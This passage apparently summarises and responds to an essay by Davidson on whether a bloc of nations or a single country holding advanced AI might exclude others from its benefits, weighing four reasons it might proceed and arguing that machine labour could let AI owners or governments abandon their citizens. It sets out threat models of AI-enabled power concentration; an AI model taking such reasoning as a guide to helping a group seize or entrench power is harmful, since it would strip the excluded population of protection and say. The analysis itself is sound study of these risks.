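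Real countries differ in economic size, which makes an American-led bloc much less secure. By Davidson's count, the United States produces 25 of the bloc's 50.5 percent of world output. It could form a majority of the bloc with any one other member, even Australia. Its economy would be about 17 times the size of Australia's, and it could then leave Australia behind too. The smaller allies have good reason to consider this before helping to exclude anyone else.

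Davidson gives four reasons why the danger might not stop a bloc or country from going ahead:

- **It might accept the risk.** People stage coups even though a coup makes the next one more likely. But a few plotters can act quickly and in secret, while an alliance would need its members to keep trade restrictions in place for years, with plenty of time for the weaker ones to reconsider.
- **A shared ideology might hold it together.** Davidson finds this one especially convincing, and thinks a bloc of democracies might never find an equally motivating reason to exclude some of its own members. Ideology hasn't prevented serious disputes, though. Acton and Panda note that the American president recently threatened the territory of Denmark, a democracy and a NATO ally.
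- **Its members might use AI to make binding promises.** Nobody knows how to build a system that would keep the strongest member to its word after it had outgrown the others. If someone did, the leader could use the same system to promise outsiders a share of its income, which would weaken the case for leaving them behind at all.
- **It might be a single country.** Its government could stop any region or group from breaking away. Davidson also finds this convincing, and it is the strongest of the four, since governments already prevent secession and tax the rich.

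Even a single country might split. One reader of the essay asked why the people who owned the AI would go on supporting everyone else. Governments can resist wealthy elites partly because they depend on the population for taxes, workers and soldiers. If machines supplied all three, a government would need its citizens less, and the owners of the machines would have less reason to obey the government. A government that controlled the machines itself could prevent a split, but whoever controlled that government could then abandon the rest of the country.
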